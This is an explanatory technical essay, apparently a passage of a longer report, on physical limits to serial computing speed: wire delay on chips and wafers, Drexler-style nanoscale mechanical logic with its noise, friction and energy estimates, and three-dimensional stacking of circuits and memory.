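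Repeaters take up space and power. According to *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications*, they may make up more than half of the logic cells on a chip. Each one sits in the silicon at the bottom of the chip, while the fastest wires are in the thick upper layers of metal, so the signal has to come down through as many as 16 layers and go back up. The thin wires at the bottom are useful only over very short distances, which one engineer told Semiconductor Engineering means three or four cells.

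### Why smaller wires don't help

Shrinking a transistor usually makes it faster, but shrinking a wire does not. If a wire becomes half as wide and half as tall, its cross-section falls to a quarter, so its resistance per millimetre quadruples. Its capacitance per millimetre stays about the same, since this depends on the proportions of the wires and the gaps between them. A connection between two neighbouring gates also becomes half as long, and because delay grows with the square of length, this cancels the increase in resistance and leaves the delay unchanged. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022) concludes that wire delay sets a minimum delay that faster transistors cannot reduce.

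Without repeaters, the delay of a wire that still has to cross the whole chip quadruples, because its length hasn't changed. Very narrow wires are slower still, because electrons scatter off their surfaces and the barrier that keeps copper from leaking into the surrounding material takes up a growing share of the width. In 2020, IEEE described wire resistance as rising exponentially.

As a partial counterargument, João Geada, chief technologist at the software company Ansys, told Semiconductor Engineering that transistors are also much closer together on average, so the delay of a given signal often hasn't grown much. This is true for signals that stay within a small block of circuits, but not for those that have to cross a large chip, and AI chips are among the largest.

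In Tachyum's design for a 5 GHz processor, a cycle lasts 200 picoseconds, and the arithmetic takes less than half of it. Moving numbers between the processor's arithmetic units takes most of the rest. An instruction can finish in one cycle if its input comes from the same unit or a nearby register, but needs two if the input comes from another unit. The company says that 93% of instructions finish in one cycle.

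### Delay per millimetre

*Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) used industry data to estimate the delay of repeated wires at 155 picoseconds per millimetre on a chip of the 28-nanometre generation and 89 picoseconds per millimetre on an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries wires between chips. The table compares these delays with those of other paths. The last column is for a 2 GHz clock, whose cycle lasts 500 picoseconds.

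| Path | Delay per millimetre (picoseconds) | Distance in one cycle at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 3.3 | 150 mm |
| Light in optical fibre | 4.8 | 105 mm |
| Circuit-board trace, at half the speed of light | 6.7 | 75 mm |
| Repeated wire, interposer | 89 | 5.6 mm |
| Repeated wire, 28-nanometre chip | 155 | 3.2 mm |
| Danilak's wire, if it has no repeaters | 1,200 for the first millimetre | 0.6 mm |

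A signal in a repeated wire on a chip therefore travels at about 1/46 of the speed of light. Newer chips have thinner wires than the 28-nanometre generation, so their delays may well be longer. Designers can offset this by using thick wires in the upper layers for the most important signals.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

Until the early 2000s, each generation of chips was faster than the last without running hotter for its size. Manufacturers shrank the transistors' dimensions and the supply voltage together, to about 0.7 of their previous values, a recipe known as Dennard scaling. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and each could switch 1.4 times as often. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it fell to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.34 of its old value. Multiplying the three factors gives

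$$2 \times 1.4 \times 0.34 \approx 1$$

so the heat from each square millimetre stayed the same.

If the voltage doesn't fall, the energy per switch drops only to 0.7 times its previous value, and the product is about 2. Heat per area then doubles with every generation, so it is eight times as high after three. IEEE places the end of Dennard scaling at about the 130-nanometre generation of 2001. Clock rates kept climbing for a few more years while chips ran hotter, until cooling became too expensive. Raising the clock rate stopped being straightforward at about 3 GHz, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Sweeping Changes for Leading Edge Chip Architectures*.

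The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold, but a small current still flows below the threshold because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. At room temperature, this current shrinks by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 volts to 0.18 volts can therefore increase the leakage by up to 100 times.

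Manufacturers accepted some increase in leakage. Hergenrother reports that the leakage of high-performance transistors rose from about 1 nanoamp per micrometre of width in the 1997 generation to about 40 in the 90-nanometre generation. Much more leakage would have made chips with hundreds of millions of transistors too hot even when idle. With the threshold voltage fixed, lowering the supply voltage slows the chip, because the current through a transistor depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

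Cooling a chip makes its transistors turn off more sharply, because the 60-millivolt figure is proportional to temperature. But the improvement stopped below about 50 kelvin in the measurements that *Compact Modeling of Oxide-Semiconductor, 2D Material, Carbon Nanotube, and Cryogenic Transistors* (Tung, 2026) used to test a model of cold transistors.

*How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* reproduces a roadmap in which the supply voltage falls from 0.65 volts in 2025 to 0.6 volts in 2031 and is still 0.6 volts in 2037. IEEE forecast in 2020 that clock rates would rise from 3.1 GHz that year to 3.5 GHz in 2025, then fall to 2.9 GHz by 2034 as wire resistance grew. If heat per unit area had to stay constant, the average rate in 2034 would be only 0.8 GHz.

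The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts, barely above the 5.5 GHz reached in 2012. AI accelerators run more slowly, mostly between 1 and 2.5 GHz. Nvidia's A100 runs at up to 1.41 GHz, and *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) gives 1.1 GHz for the Wafer-Scale Engine, a Cerebras processor that takes up most of a silicon wafer. The accelerators' slower clocks allow a lower voltage, which saves energy on every operation, and the chips make up the lost throughput by running many more arithmetic units in parallel.

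### Crossing a die, a wafer and a rack

A large die (a single chip cut from a wafer) is about 30 millimetres across. At 155 picoseconds per millimetre, a signal takes 4.7 nanoseconds to cross it, or about nine cycles at 2 GHz. Light in a vacuum would cross it in a fifth of a cycle. The trip often takes longer because large chips send data over a shared network of wires, and waiting for a turn on that network can add tens of cycles.

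The current Cerebras chip, the WSE-3, has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which makes it 215 millimetres on a side. A signal on a wire with repeaters would take 33 nanoseconds, or 67 cycles at 2 GHz, to travel from one edge to the other.

Instead of such wires, Cerebras gives each of the chip's hundreds of thousands of cores a router that exchanges data only with its four neighbours, and each hop takes one cycle. *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026) reports that crossing the entire wafer takes 1,744 cycles, which is 1.6 microseconds at 1.1 GHz. The route runs along two sides of the square, about 430 millimetres, so each hop covers a quarter of a millimetre. A repeated wire could carry the signal that far in about 40 picoseconds, but the routers pass data on only once per clock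 cycle, or every 909 picoseconds. Data therefore takes about 24 times as long to cross the wafer through the routers as it would through repeated wires.

This matters little when a core needs data only from its neighbours, which takes about five cycles including the time to get into and out of the routers, but it matters a great deal when every core has to wait for all the others. *MeshRT* (2026) gives the WSE-3's layout as 762 by 1,172 cores and reports that the time to synchronise the whole chip grows with the sum of those two numbers. A serial calculation that had to cross the wafer at every step could take only about 630,000 steps per second, although the chip runs at more than a billion cycles per second. Crossing the wafer is still roughly 16,000 times faster than sending a signal between distant regions of the human cortex, which takes 25 milliseconds.

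A rack, the cabinet that holds a data centre's servers, is about two metres tall. A signal would travel that distance in 13 nanoseconds through a copper cable at half the speed of light, or in 9.5 nanoseconds through optical fibre. At 2 GHz, these times are 27 and 19 cycles, both less than half the time a repeated wire would need to cross the wafer. Distance is therefore a poor guide to delay within a rack. The electronics at each end, which prepare, route and check the data, usually cause most of the delay between chips. These delays affect how quickly a language model can produce text.

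The main source of delay changes with scale. Within a small block of circuits, gates and short wires each take a large share of the cycle. Over more than a few millimetres of chip, wires with repeaters cause most of the delay. Across a wafer, most of it comes from the routers, and between chips it comes mainly from the equipment that sends and receives the data.

### How much faster transistors or wires could get

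Silicon transistors have little room left to get faster, according to the industry's roadmap, which forecasts that their intrinsic delay will fall from 1.06 picoseconds in 2025 to 0.84 in 2037, a reduction of a fifth in 12 years. Circuits can still improve faster than this with new manufacturing processes. The chipmaker TSMC's 2-nanometre process offers a 15% speed gain over its predecessor, according to Semiconductor Digest. If every generation gave 15%, doubling the speed would take five generations, or 10 to 15 years at the usual pace.

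Other materials might switch faster than silicon. Tung fitted a model to measurements of experimental transistors with channels ten nanometres long, then simulated a ring of 17 gates built from them. Transistors made from carbon nanotubes had a delay of 0.15 picoseconds, about a seventh of the roadmap's figure for 2025. Those made from molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor a few atoms thick, were slower than silicon, at 1.7 picoseconds. Both results are best cases, because the simulation left out stray capacitance and other losses. The nanotube transistors also turned off poorly when the voltage across them was high, and they would leak heavily in a real chip. Tung expects silicon to remain dominant for ordinary logic in the foreseeable future.

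Even a transistor seven times faster would not make a processor seven times faster. Wires account for more than half of the delay on a chip's slowest paths, according to *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications*. If they account for exactly half and don't improve, the path becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/7} \approx 1.75$$

times faster. In a well-designed repeated wire, faster repeaters do help, because the delay is proportional to the square root of the repeater's own delay. Repeaters seven times faster would therefore make the wire about 2.6 times faster. If all of the wire delay were of this kind, the whole path would be almost four times faster. The truth is probably nearer the lower figure, because many of the wires on these paths are too short for repeaters. In recent generations, IEEE found, the largest part of the delay typically comes from the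 resistance of the wire and the load at its far end, which a stronger gate at the near end cannot fix.

Better wires would help most on long connections. A signal moving at the speed of light would cross a chip 46 times faster than it does on wires with repeaters, but no metal wire thin enough to pack densely comes close to that speed. Cobalt conducts better than copper in wires narrower than about 20 to 30 nanometres, so using it slows the loss of conductivity as wires shrink. Stacking circuits in layers would shorten the wires. If gates and wires each account for half of a path's delay, eliminating the wire delay would only double the path's speed.

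Heat would then limit how much of this speed a chip could use. On present evidence, better transistors and wires might make each serial step of a conventional chip a few times faster, and a factor of ten would be optimistic. A much larger gain would have to come from using fewer cycles for each useful step. There is far more room for improvement there, because Erdil estimates that an A100 uses 28 million cycles for a single token.

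## Nanoscale mechanical logic

Mechanical logic represents a bit by the position of a solid part instead of by electric charge. It is older than electronics. Thomas Fowler built a calculating device from sliding wooden rods in the 1840s, and in 1954 Marvin Minsky and R. Silver made a computer from hydraulic logic elements that ran at about 30 steps per second, as Freitas recounts in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999).

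Such machines are slow mainly because their parts have to move a long way. At 10 metres per second, a part takes a millisecond to travel one centimetre but only 0.1 nanoseconds to travel one nanometre. A mechanical computer with molecule-sized parts could therefore have a clock rate similar to a silicon chip's. Drexler designed one, called rod logic, in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and later in chapter 12 of *Nanosystems*, but nobody has built it.

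### How sliding rods compute

Rod logic uses stiff rods about one nanometre wide that slide lengthwise through channels in a solid housing. Each rod has two positions, one for 0 and one for 1, and small knobs stick out from its side. Where an input rod crosses an output rod at right angles, a knob on the input rod can block a knob on the output rod and stop the output rod from sliding. Moving the input rod takes its knob out of the way.

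This is enough to make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. Designers can build every other logic function from NAND gates. One cycle of the gate goes like this:

1. Two input rods slide to their positions. Each has a knob that blocks the output rod if the input is 0 and leaves it free if the input is 1.
2. The clock pulls on the output rod through a spring.
3. If both inputs are 1, the output rod slides. If either is 0, the rod stays where it is and the spring stretches instead.
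4. The next gate treats the slid position as 0 and the blocked position as 1, so the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1.
5. The clock lets the output rod and its spring return to their starting positions, and then the input rods return to theirs.

A stretched spring returns most of its energy to the clock. The gate also erases no information, because the output rod moves back while the inputs that determined its position are still in place. The gate can therefore release less heat than the Landauer limit.

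A register, which stores a bit, does erase information. In the version Freitas describes, the bit is the position of a small ball on one side or the other of a movable barrier. To clear the register, the machine lowers the barrier, letting the ball move freely between the two sides, and then a spring-loaded rod pushes the ball to the 0 side. The push turns about kT ln 2 of work into heat. To store a 0, the machine raises the barrier again. To store a 1, an input rod first pushes the ball across against the spring, and the barrier then rises to trap it there. The work done on the spring can be recovered when the spring-loaded rod retracts.

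The clock is also mechanical. Freitas describes an electrostatic motor that turns a crankshaft, which drives a rod back and forth about a billion times per second. A sloping surface on this rod pushes a follower rod up and down, and the follower's strokes are the clock signal. A flywheel evens out the flow of energy.

### Drexler's processor

Drexler's example processor has a million gates, 100,000 logic rods and 10,000 registers in a cube about 400 nanometres wide. A rod switches in 0.1 nanoseconds, the clock runs at about 1 GHz, and the processor uses about 60 nanowatts. Freitas puts its speed at about a billion operations per second, ten times that of a typical desktop computer in 1998.

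These figures are consistent. The gates take up 16 cubic nanometres each and fill a quarter of the cube, which leaves room for the clock drive and the housing. The main control circuits need three rod movements in a row to compute their outputs. Each movement takes 0.1 nanoseconds, so three forwards and three back take 0.6 nanoseconds, which fits within a one-nanosecond cycle.

Friction in the gates accounts for only part of the power. Each gate releases about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, less than 1/200 of the Landauer limit, so a million gates at 1 GHz release 13 nanowatts. If each of the 10,000 registers erases one bit per cycle at the Landauer limit, the registers release another 29 nanowatts. The remaining 18 nanowatts presumably go to the clock drive and to losses above the minimum.

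### Links and rotary joints

Rod logic needs many kinds of parts, including springs, cams and sliding surfaces, and each can cause friction and manufacturing problems. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) describes a computer that needs only stiff bars, called links, and joints that let them rotate.

The basic device is a lock, made of two parallelograms of links joined by another link. Each parallelogram can lean to one side, representing 0 when upright and 1 when leaning. When one leans, it tilts the connecting link out of parallel with the sides of the other parallelogram, which jams that parallelogram. The two parallelograms can therefore never both be 1.

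The other device is a balance, a bar with one joint in the middle and one at each end. When the clock pushes the middle joint and a lock holds one end still, the other end moves. The data determine which end is locked and therefore which end moves. Each bit uses two links, one that moves to signal 0 and another that moves to signal 1. A NAND gate is a series of balances and locks in which a single push from the clock takes a path that depends on the inputs.

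A memory cell combines one balance with two locks that hold the incoming bit and another lock for the output. A clock with four phases moves bits along a row of such cells. Within one cycle, two neighbouring cells work as follows:

1. The clock pushes the balance of cell 1, which copies the cell's bit to its output and into the holding locks of cell 2.
2. The clock pushes the balance of cell 2, which copies the bit to that cell's output.
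3. The clock retracts cell 1, while cell 2 keeps the bit.
4. The clock retracts cell 2, which has by then passed the bit on.

Since a bit advances one cell every quarter of a cycle, a row of eight one-bit adders finishes an addition in two cycles. The clock keeps forces from building up in a large machine, because a push can't travel more than two cells before it meets a closed lock.

Merkle and colleagues analyse a molecular lock running at 100 MHz. At that speed, an eight-bit addition would take 20 nanoseconds, about 60 times as long as a one-cycle addition on a 3 GHz electronic processor. The lock would have about 120,000 atoms and measure 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of a rod-logic gate.

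In return, the friction would be extremely low. The estimate comes from a simulation by Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, of a small diamond rotor held at each end by a single chemical bond that can twist. The energy lost to friction is

$$E = \frac{c\,\varphi^2}{t}$$

where φ is the angle of the turn in radians, t is the time it takes, and c is a drag constant of 2.4 × 10⁻³⁵ in standard units. Turning one radian (57 degrees) in ten nanoseconds costs 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per joint, about a millionth of the Landauer limit. A whole lock has several joints and would lose roughly ten times as much. The computer would need reversible logic to benefit from such low friction.

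### Signals at the speed of sound

Pushing one end of a rod does not move the other end at once. The push travels along the rod as a compression wave, at the speed of sound in the material:

$$v = \sqrt{Y/\rho}$$

Here Y is the material's stiffness and ρ is its density. Diamond has a stiffness of about 1.05 × 10¹² pascals and a density of 3,500 kilograms per cubic metre, so sound travels through it at about 17 kilometres per second, faster than through almost any other material.

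| Signal | Time to travel 10 centimetres | Distance in one nanosecond |
|---|---|---|
| Fast nerve fibre, at 100 m/s | 1 millisecond | 0.1 micrometres |
| Push on a diamond rod | 6 microseconds | 17 micrometres |
| On-chip wire with repeaters | 16 nanoseconds | 6.5 millimetres |
| Light in a vacuum | 0.3 nanoseconds | 300 millimetres |

A signal travels along a diamond rod about 170 times faster than along a fast nerve fibre, but about 370 times slower than along a chip's wires with repeaters and 17,000 times slower than light.

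A mechanical computer can make up for the slowness of sound by being small. Sound crosses Drexler's 400-nanometre processor in about 23 picoseconds, a small fraction of its clock cycle. An electrical signal travels faster, but it takes 4.7 nanoseconds to cross a large silicon die, 200 times as long, because it has 75,000 times as far to go.

The advantage disappears as the machine grows. At 1 GHz, a push on a rod travels only 17 micrometres per cycle, so it would take about 580 cycles to cross a one-centimetre block of mechanical processors and 5,800 cycles to cross ten centimetres. A signal would take nearly nine microseconds to cross a brain-sized machine 15 centimetres wide. Since the cortex's delay is 25 milliseconds, a mechanical copy of the brain could run at most about 2,900 times faster than the original. For a million-fold speedup, the machine could be no more than 0.43 millimetres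 across, whereas one that used light could be 7.5 metres across.

A language model might fit into a very small machine. Freitas estimates that memory made of register rods could hold about ten million bits per cubic micrometre. At one byte per parameter, the memory for the 175-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would fill a cube 52 micrometres wide, excluding processors and cooling. Sound would cross that cube in three nanoseconds.

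Mechanical processors could also communicate using electrical or optical signals. Merkle and colleagues suggest several ways to connect them to electronics. For example, a moving link could change a circuit's capacitance or tilt a mirror that reflects a light beam. A large machine could use mechanical logic within small blocks and send signals between them by wire or light, though each signal would have to be converted at both ends.

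### Whether electronics is 1,000 times faster

Freitas wrote in 1999 that mechanical computers would almost certainly be slower than nanoscale electronic ones. He wrote that mechanical devices may be limited to switching times of about 50 picoseconds, while electronic devices may be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. His reasons were that atomic nuclei are at least 1,000 times heavier than electrons and that electrical signals can travel about 10,000 times faster than sound does in diamond.

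That comparison is between the ultimate limits of two kinds of switch. It implies that an electronic device could switch in 5 to 50 femtoseconds, at a rate of 20 to 200 terahertz. Those rates exceed Frank's room-temperature limit of 8.7 terahertz, so the electrons would need an effective temperature of about 700 to 7,000 kelvin. The ratio is also a poor guide to working processors, as the table shows.

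| What is compared | Mechanical | Electronic | Electronic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching limit, according to Freitas | 50 ps | 0.005–0.05 ps | 1,000–10,000 times |
| Rod in Drexler's design and current transistor | 100 ps | 1.06 ps | 94 times |
| Signal over one millimetre, diamond rod and repeated wire | 58 ns | 0.155 ns | 370 times |
| Twenty gates in a row | 2 ns | 0.3–0.5 ns | 4–7 times |
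| Clock rate | 1 GHz | 1–6 GHz | 1–6 times |

The gap in clock rates is small because a silicon chip's cycle lasts about 270 transistor delays, while a cycle of Drexler's processor lasts ten rod movements. But processors with equal clock rates can differ in serial speed. A silicon processor passes a signal through about 20 gates per cycle, and 20 rod movements in sequence, at 0.1 nanoseconds each, would take two nanoseconds. Rod logic could make up some of this difference, because one rod can cross many inputs and so do the work of several small gates. On these figures, a rod-logic processor would take each serial step a few times more slowly than a present-day chip.

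Mechanical logic therefore gives little reason to expect AI systems that think much faster than silicon would allow. It does suggest that a machine could reach roughly silicon's speed without moving charge through transistors.

### Size, energy and heat

The design's advantages are its small size and low energy use. *Open notebook*, Kakama's notes on building rod logic, gives a gate width of 50 nanometres for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. At that width, one layer of silicon 400 nanometres square has room for 64 gates, while Drexler's cube holds a million on the same area. Freitas calculates that a mechanical processor about as complex as the Intel 4004, the 2,300-transistor chip of 1971, could fit in a cube 33 nanometres wide.

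*Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (Seet, Ouldridge and Doye, 2022) cites an estimated minimum of 100 kT, or 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature, for switching a standard silicon transistor. At that energy per switch, a million transistors each switching once per cycle at 1 GHz would use 0.41 milliwatts, nearly 7,000 times the power of Drexler's whole processor.

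Packing so many gates together creates a cooling problem all the same. Sixty nanowatts in a 400-nanometre cube is about 10¹² watts per cubic metre. A cubic centimetre is a millionth of a cubic metre, so one packed solid with these processors would release

$$10^{12} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{6}\ \text{watts}$$

or one megawatt, from about 16 trillion processors. Drexler's branching coolant channels could remove about 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, or 60 kilowatts through all six faces of the cube. Only about 6% of the processors could then run at once. The largest solid block that could run at full speed would be 0.6 millimetres wide, which is close to the 0.43 millimetres that the speed of sound allows for a million-fold copy of the brain.

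Freitas reports Merkle's suggestion that using nearly reversible operations throughout could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold. The cubic centimetre would then release ten kilowatts, which the same channels could handle.

### Thermal noise

The thermal jostling that can flip an electronic switch could also let a rod slip past a knob that should have stopped it. The defence is stiffness. A rod resists stretching like a spring with stiffness κ, and heat stretches and squeezes it by a typical distance of

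$$\sqrt{kT/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{YA}{L}$$

where A is the rod's cross-section and L its length. A diamond rod one nanometre square and 400 nanometres long, the full width of the processor, would fluctuate by about 0.04 nanometres. Shorter rods would fluctuate less.

Suppose an error requires the rod to stretch randomly by half a nanometre. This takes about 80 kT of energy, and the chance of it happening at a given moment is roughly e⁻⁸⁰, or 2 × 10⁻³⁵. A processor with a million such gates, each working a billion times per second, would practically never make this error. But the result depends heavily on stiffness. If the rods were half as stiff, the energy would be 40 kT, and the same processor would make an error about every four minutes. Rods can also bend, which this calculation leaves out.

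Seet and colleagues studied the problem by simulating much smaller gates, with clusters of atoms represented as beads. The gates don't represent particular molecules, but the simulation includes random thermal motion and air drag. A single NAND gate at 1.44 GHz made no errors in 120,000 runs, even at four times room temperature on the absolute scale.

Connecting the gates directly made them unreliable. The last gate gave the wrong output in 4.6% of runs with two gates in a row and in 12.9% with three. A chain of connected parts is less stiff than a single part, and the clock drove all the gates at once, before the signal reached the later ones.

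Seet and colleagues fixed this by engaging the gates one after another and strengthening each gate's output before passing it on. Four gates in a row at 2.87 GHz then made no errors in 60,000 runs at up to three times room temperature. They also simulated a half-adder, a three-gate circuit that adds two bits. Extra parts to strengthen its signals nearly eliminated the errors at twice room temperature, but one set increased the signal's travel time by 20% and another by 17%. Noise therefore seems manageable in small circuits, though the remedies slow every chain of dependent gates.

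### Friction

Drexler's friction estimates could be too low. If friction in the gates were 100 times as high as he calculated, they would release 1.3 microwatts instead of 13 nanowatts. The processor would still use roughly 300 times less power than the million transistors at their estimated minimum, but a solid cubic centimetre would release about 20 megawatts. If friction were 1,000 times as high, the gates would release 13 microwatts, the processor would use roughly 30 times less power than the transistors, and a solid cubic centimetre would release about 200 megawatts.

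Slowing the clock would bring the heat back down, because the power lost to friction falls with the square of the clock rate, as in other reversible devices. The processor would have to run at 100 MHz to return to 13 nanowatts if friction were 100 times higher, and at about 32 MHz if it were 1,000 times higher. A thousandfold underestimate of friction would therefore make a densely packed machine about 30 times slower.

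Differences of this size are plausible because friction depends strongly on the type of bearing. Hogg and colleagues also simulated one carbon nanotube turning inside another and found 120 times as much friction as in their single-bond joint. Rod logic depends on sliding surfaces, so it may behave more like the nanotubes.

Their method infers friction from the rotor's random jitter, since the same atomic collisions that jostle a rotor also slow it down. For the nanotubes, the result agreed with the friction they found by letting the inner tube slow down, and with an earlier simulation by other researchers. The estimate for the joint is less certain. The rotor would take about 70 nanoseconds, plus or minus 40, to slow substantially, and each simulation lasted only 5 nanoseconds.

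Even nanotube friction would be acceptable for the link-and-joint design. A one-radian turn in ten nanoseconds would dissipate 2.9 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, 10,000 times less than the Landauer limit.

All these friction figures come from simulations. Hogg and colleagues point out that measurements on molecular machines are often difficult, and impossible for machines that no one can make. They cite one experiment in which rotating a crowded bond in a molecule on a surface took 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or about 12 kT. That is an upper bound on the heat released, because a well-designed machine could recover much of the work. Outside checks of Drexler's calculations are also incomplete. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a chapter-by-chapter assessment, covers the first five chapters of the book but not yet those on energy dissipation and computation.

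### The energy of moving parts

Seet and colleagues raise a different objection to earlier designs, arguing that friction may not be the largest energy loss. The parts have to start and stop during every cycle, and their kinetic energy turns into heat unless the machine recovers it each time.

The numbers that Merkle and colleagues give for their lock allow an estimate. They assume that half its mass, 9 × 10⁻²² kilograms, swings back and forth at up to 6.3 metres per second. Its energy of motion is then

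$$\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 \times 10^{-22} \times 6.3^2 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-20}\ \text{joules}$$

or about 4 kT. This is hundreds of thousands of times the lock's friction loss, so even a small failure to recover it would dominate.

How much energy a machine could recover depends on the quality of its springs. Seet and colleagues report that the tiny arms of atomic force microscopes, vibrating at 10 to 100 MHz in a very high vacuum, lose between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of their energy per radian of oscillation (a full cycle is about 6.3 radians). At those rates, the lock would lose 10⁻²³ to 10⁻²² joules per cycle, which is about 500 to 5,000 times its friction loss but still well below the Landauer limit.

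At 1 GHz the parts would move ten times as fast and have 100 times the kinetic energy. With the poorer springs, the lock would lose about 10⁻²⁰ joules per cycle, four times the Landauer limit. Seet and colleagues expect real logic gates to do worse than these purpose-built arms, particularly at high frequencies. The objection is therefore strong against claims that fast mechanical logic would use almost no energy, but weaker against the claim that it could use less than transistors, since 10⁻²⁰ joules is still about 40 times below the estimated minimum for switching one.

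Their own gates avoid the problem because they are so small and light that, even at 2.87 GHz, the driven motion adds at most 0.3 kT to the parts' thermal energy. In the simulations, the work needed per operation was proportional to the clock rate, as expected for a reversible machine.

### What exists so far

Researchers have built some parts of such machines, and larger versions of other parts. In 1990, engineers at the University of Minnesota made NAND and NOR gates from sliding elements about 30 micrometres in size, roughly 30,000 times the width of Drexler's rods. In 1996, a team at IBM in Zurich used the tip of a microscope to slide individual carbon-60 molecules along a step in a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. The same year, another group made a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nanometres in size and operated it with an atomic force microscope. According to Freitas, the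 group noted in their paper that the latch resembled one of Drexler's gates.

Gigahertz speeds are less speculative than some other parts of the idea. Roukes (2004) described nanoscale mechanical devices as a prospect for computing at microwave frequencies and in less than a nanosecond. Nested nanotubes exist, and chemists have made molecular "nanocars" whose wheels turn on the same kind of bond as the joint Hogg and colleagues simulated.

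None of these works reports a molecular computer, or even a working molecular version of Drexler's gate. Merkle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no working system yet used their approach. They proposed a test model with 3D-printed links on a pegboard, and a microscopic version that could be made with ordinary micromachining methods. With features two micrometres wide, the mechanical equivalent of the Intel 4004 would cover a chip 2.8 centimetres square. In 2022, Seet and colleagues wrote that chemists could not yet efficiently make gates like the ones they had simulated. Kakama still lists demonstrating a single gate that matches TSMC's 3-nanometre process in either size or energy per switch as a future step.

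## Three-dimensional circuits

Drexler's mechanical processor is compact partly because its gates fill a volume. The transistors of a silicon chip lie in a single layer, so a chip with more of them has to be wider, and signals take longer to cross it. Stacking circuits in layers would shorten the distance signals travel. Chipmakers have started stacking circuits, but mainly memory, because a solid block of logic would be very hard to cool.

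### A sheet and a cube

If 10¹² circuit elements are spaced 100 nanometres apart in a flat square, each side has a million elements and is 10 centimetres long. In a cube with the same spacing, each edge has only 10,000 elements and is one millimetre long.

Wires on a chip run at right angles to one another, so a signal between opposite corners travels 20 centimetres in the sheet and 3 millimetres in the cube. In wires with repeaters, a signal takes 155 picoseconds to travel a millimetre, so it would cross the sheet in 31 nanoseconds, or 62 cycles of a 2 GHz clock, and the cube in 0.47 nanoseconds, just under one cycle.

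The cube's advantage grows with the size of the machine, because a sheet's width increases with the square root of the number of elements and a cube's width with the cube root. A sheet of a million elements is ten times as wide as the equivalent cube, while a sheet of 10¹² is 100 times as wide. A signal travels 3.2 millimetres in one 2 GHz cycle, far enough to reach about 2 billion elements in a large sheet and 44 trillion in a large solid block.

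The drawback is that the cube has very little surface. Its six faces add up to 6 square millimetres, while one face of the sheet has 10,000:

$$\frac{10{,}000\ \text{mm}^2}{6\ \text{mm}^2} \approx 1{,}700$$

If every element switches once per cycle at 1 GHz and releases 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules (the estimated minimum for a standard silicon transistor), either machine produces 410 watts of heat. The sheet has to shed about 4 watts per square centimetre, which is easy, but the cube has to shed 6.8 kilowatts per square centimetre, nearly 70 times what ordinary chip cooling can remove. Drexler's branching coolant channels could remove that much at the surface, but the heat would first have to travel there from the interior. Even if the cube conducted heat as well as pure silicon, its centre would be about 150 °C hotter than its faces.

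With ordinary cooling, the cube could release only 6 watts. Its designers could lower the clock rate to 15 MHz, but each cycle would then last 68 nanoseconds, twice as long as a signal takes to cross the sheet. Or they could keep the clock at 1 GHz and let only 1.5% of the elements switch in any one cycle. Memory is much easier to stack than logic because most stored bits are already idle at any moment.

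### Three ways to stack

Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor. The dies contain DRAM, the standard type of main memory, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Small solder joints called microbumps connect the stack and the processor to a shared silicon interposer. According to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, a stack of HBM4, the current generation, has up to 16 dies within a height of 775 micrometres. It has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 for a memory module on a circuit board. Each line runs at about the same speed in both, so the stack delivers about 40 times as much data, up to 2 terabytes per second. An HBM stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so it has about 17 data lines per square millimetre.

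A denser method is to bond the processor directly to a memory die, with their wired surfaces facing each other. The connections can then cover the whole area of the chip, whereas data from HBM has to enter through the processor's edges. Microbumps 36 micrometres apart leave room for about 770 connections per square millimetre. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads without solder, allows much closer spacing.

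The densest method is to build each layer of circuits directly on top of the last, which engineers call monolithic integration. The vertical connections are the same kind that join the layers of wiring in an ordinary chip, and *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018) notes that they can be just as close together. Making silicon transistors normally takes temperatures of 1,000 °C or more, but anything above about 400 °C can damage the circuits underneath. The upper layers therefore need devices that can be made at lower temperatures, such as carbon nanotube transistors.

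The energy figures in the table come from d-Matrix, an AI chip designer, and from a panel slide by Ralph Wittig of AMD, published by Stanford University (2026). A picojoule (pJ) is 10⁻¹² joules. The spacings for hybrid bonding and monolithic layers are examples, since they vary by process.

| Kind of stacking | Spacing of connections | Connections per square millimetre | Energy to move one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
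| HBM4 beside the processor | – | 17 data lines | 2.4–3.5 pJ |
| Dies face to face, microbumps | 36 µm | 770 | 0.37 pJ |
| Dies face to face, hybrid bonds | 9 µm | 12,000 | about 0.2 pJ |
| Layers built one on another | 0.5 µm | 4 million | – |

Memory on a circuit board uses about 12 picojoules per bit, according to Wittig's slide. Stacking saves energy mostly by shortening the wires, which then need less charge. According to Wittig, moving data can account for up to 90% of the power used by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most of that movement is sideways.

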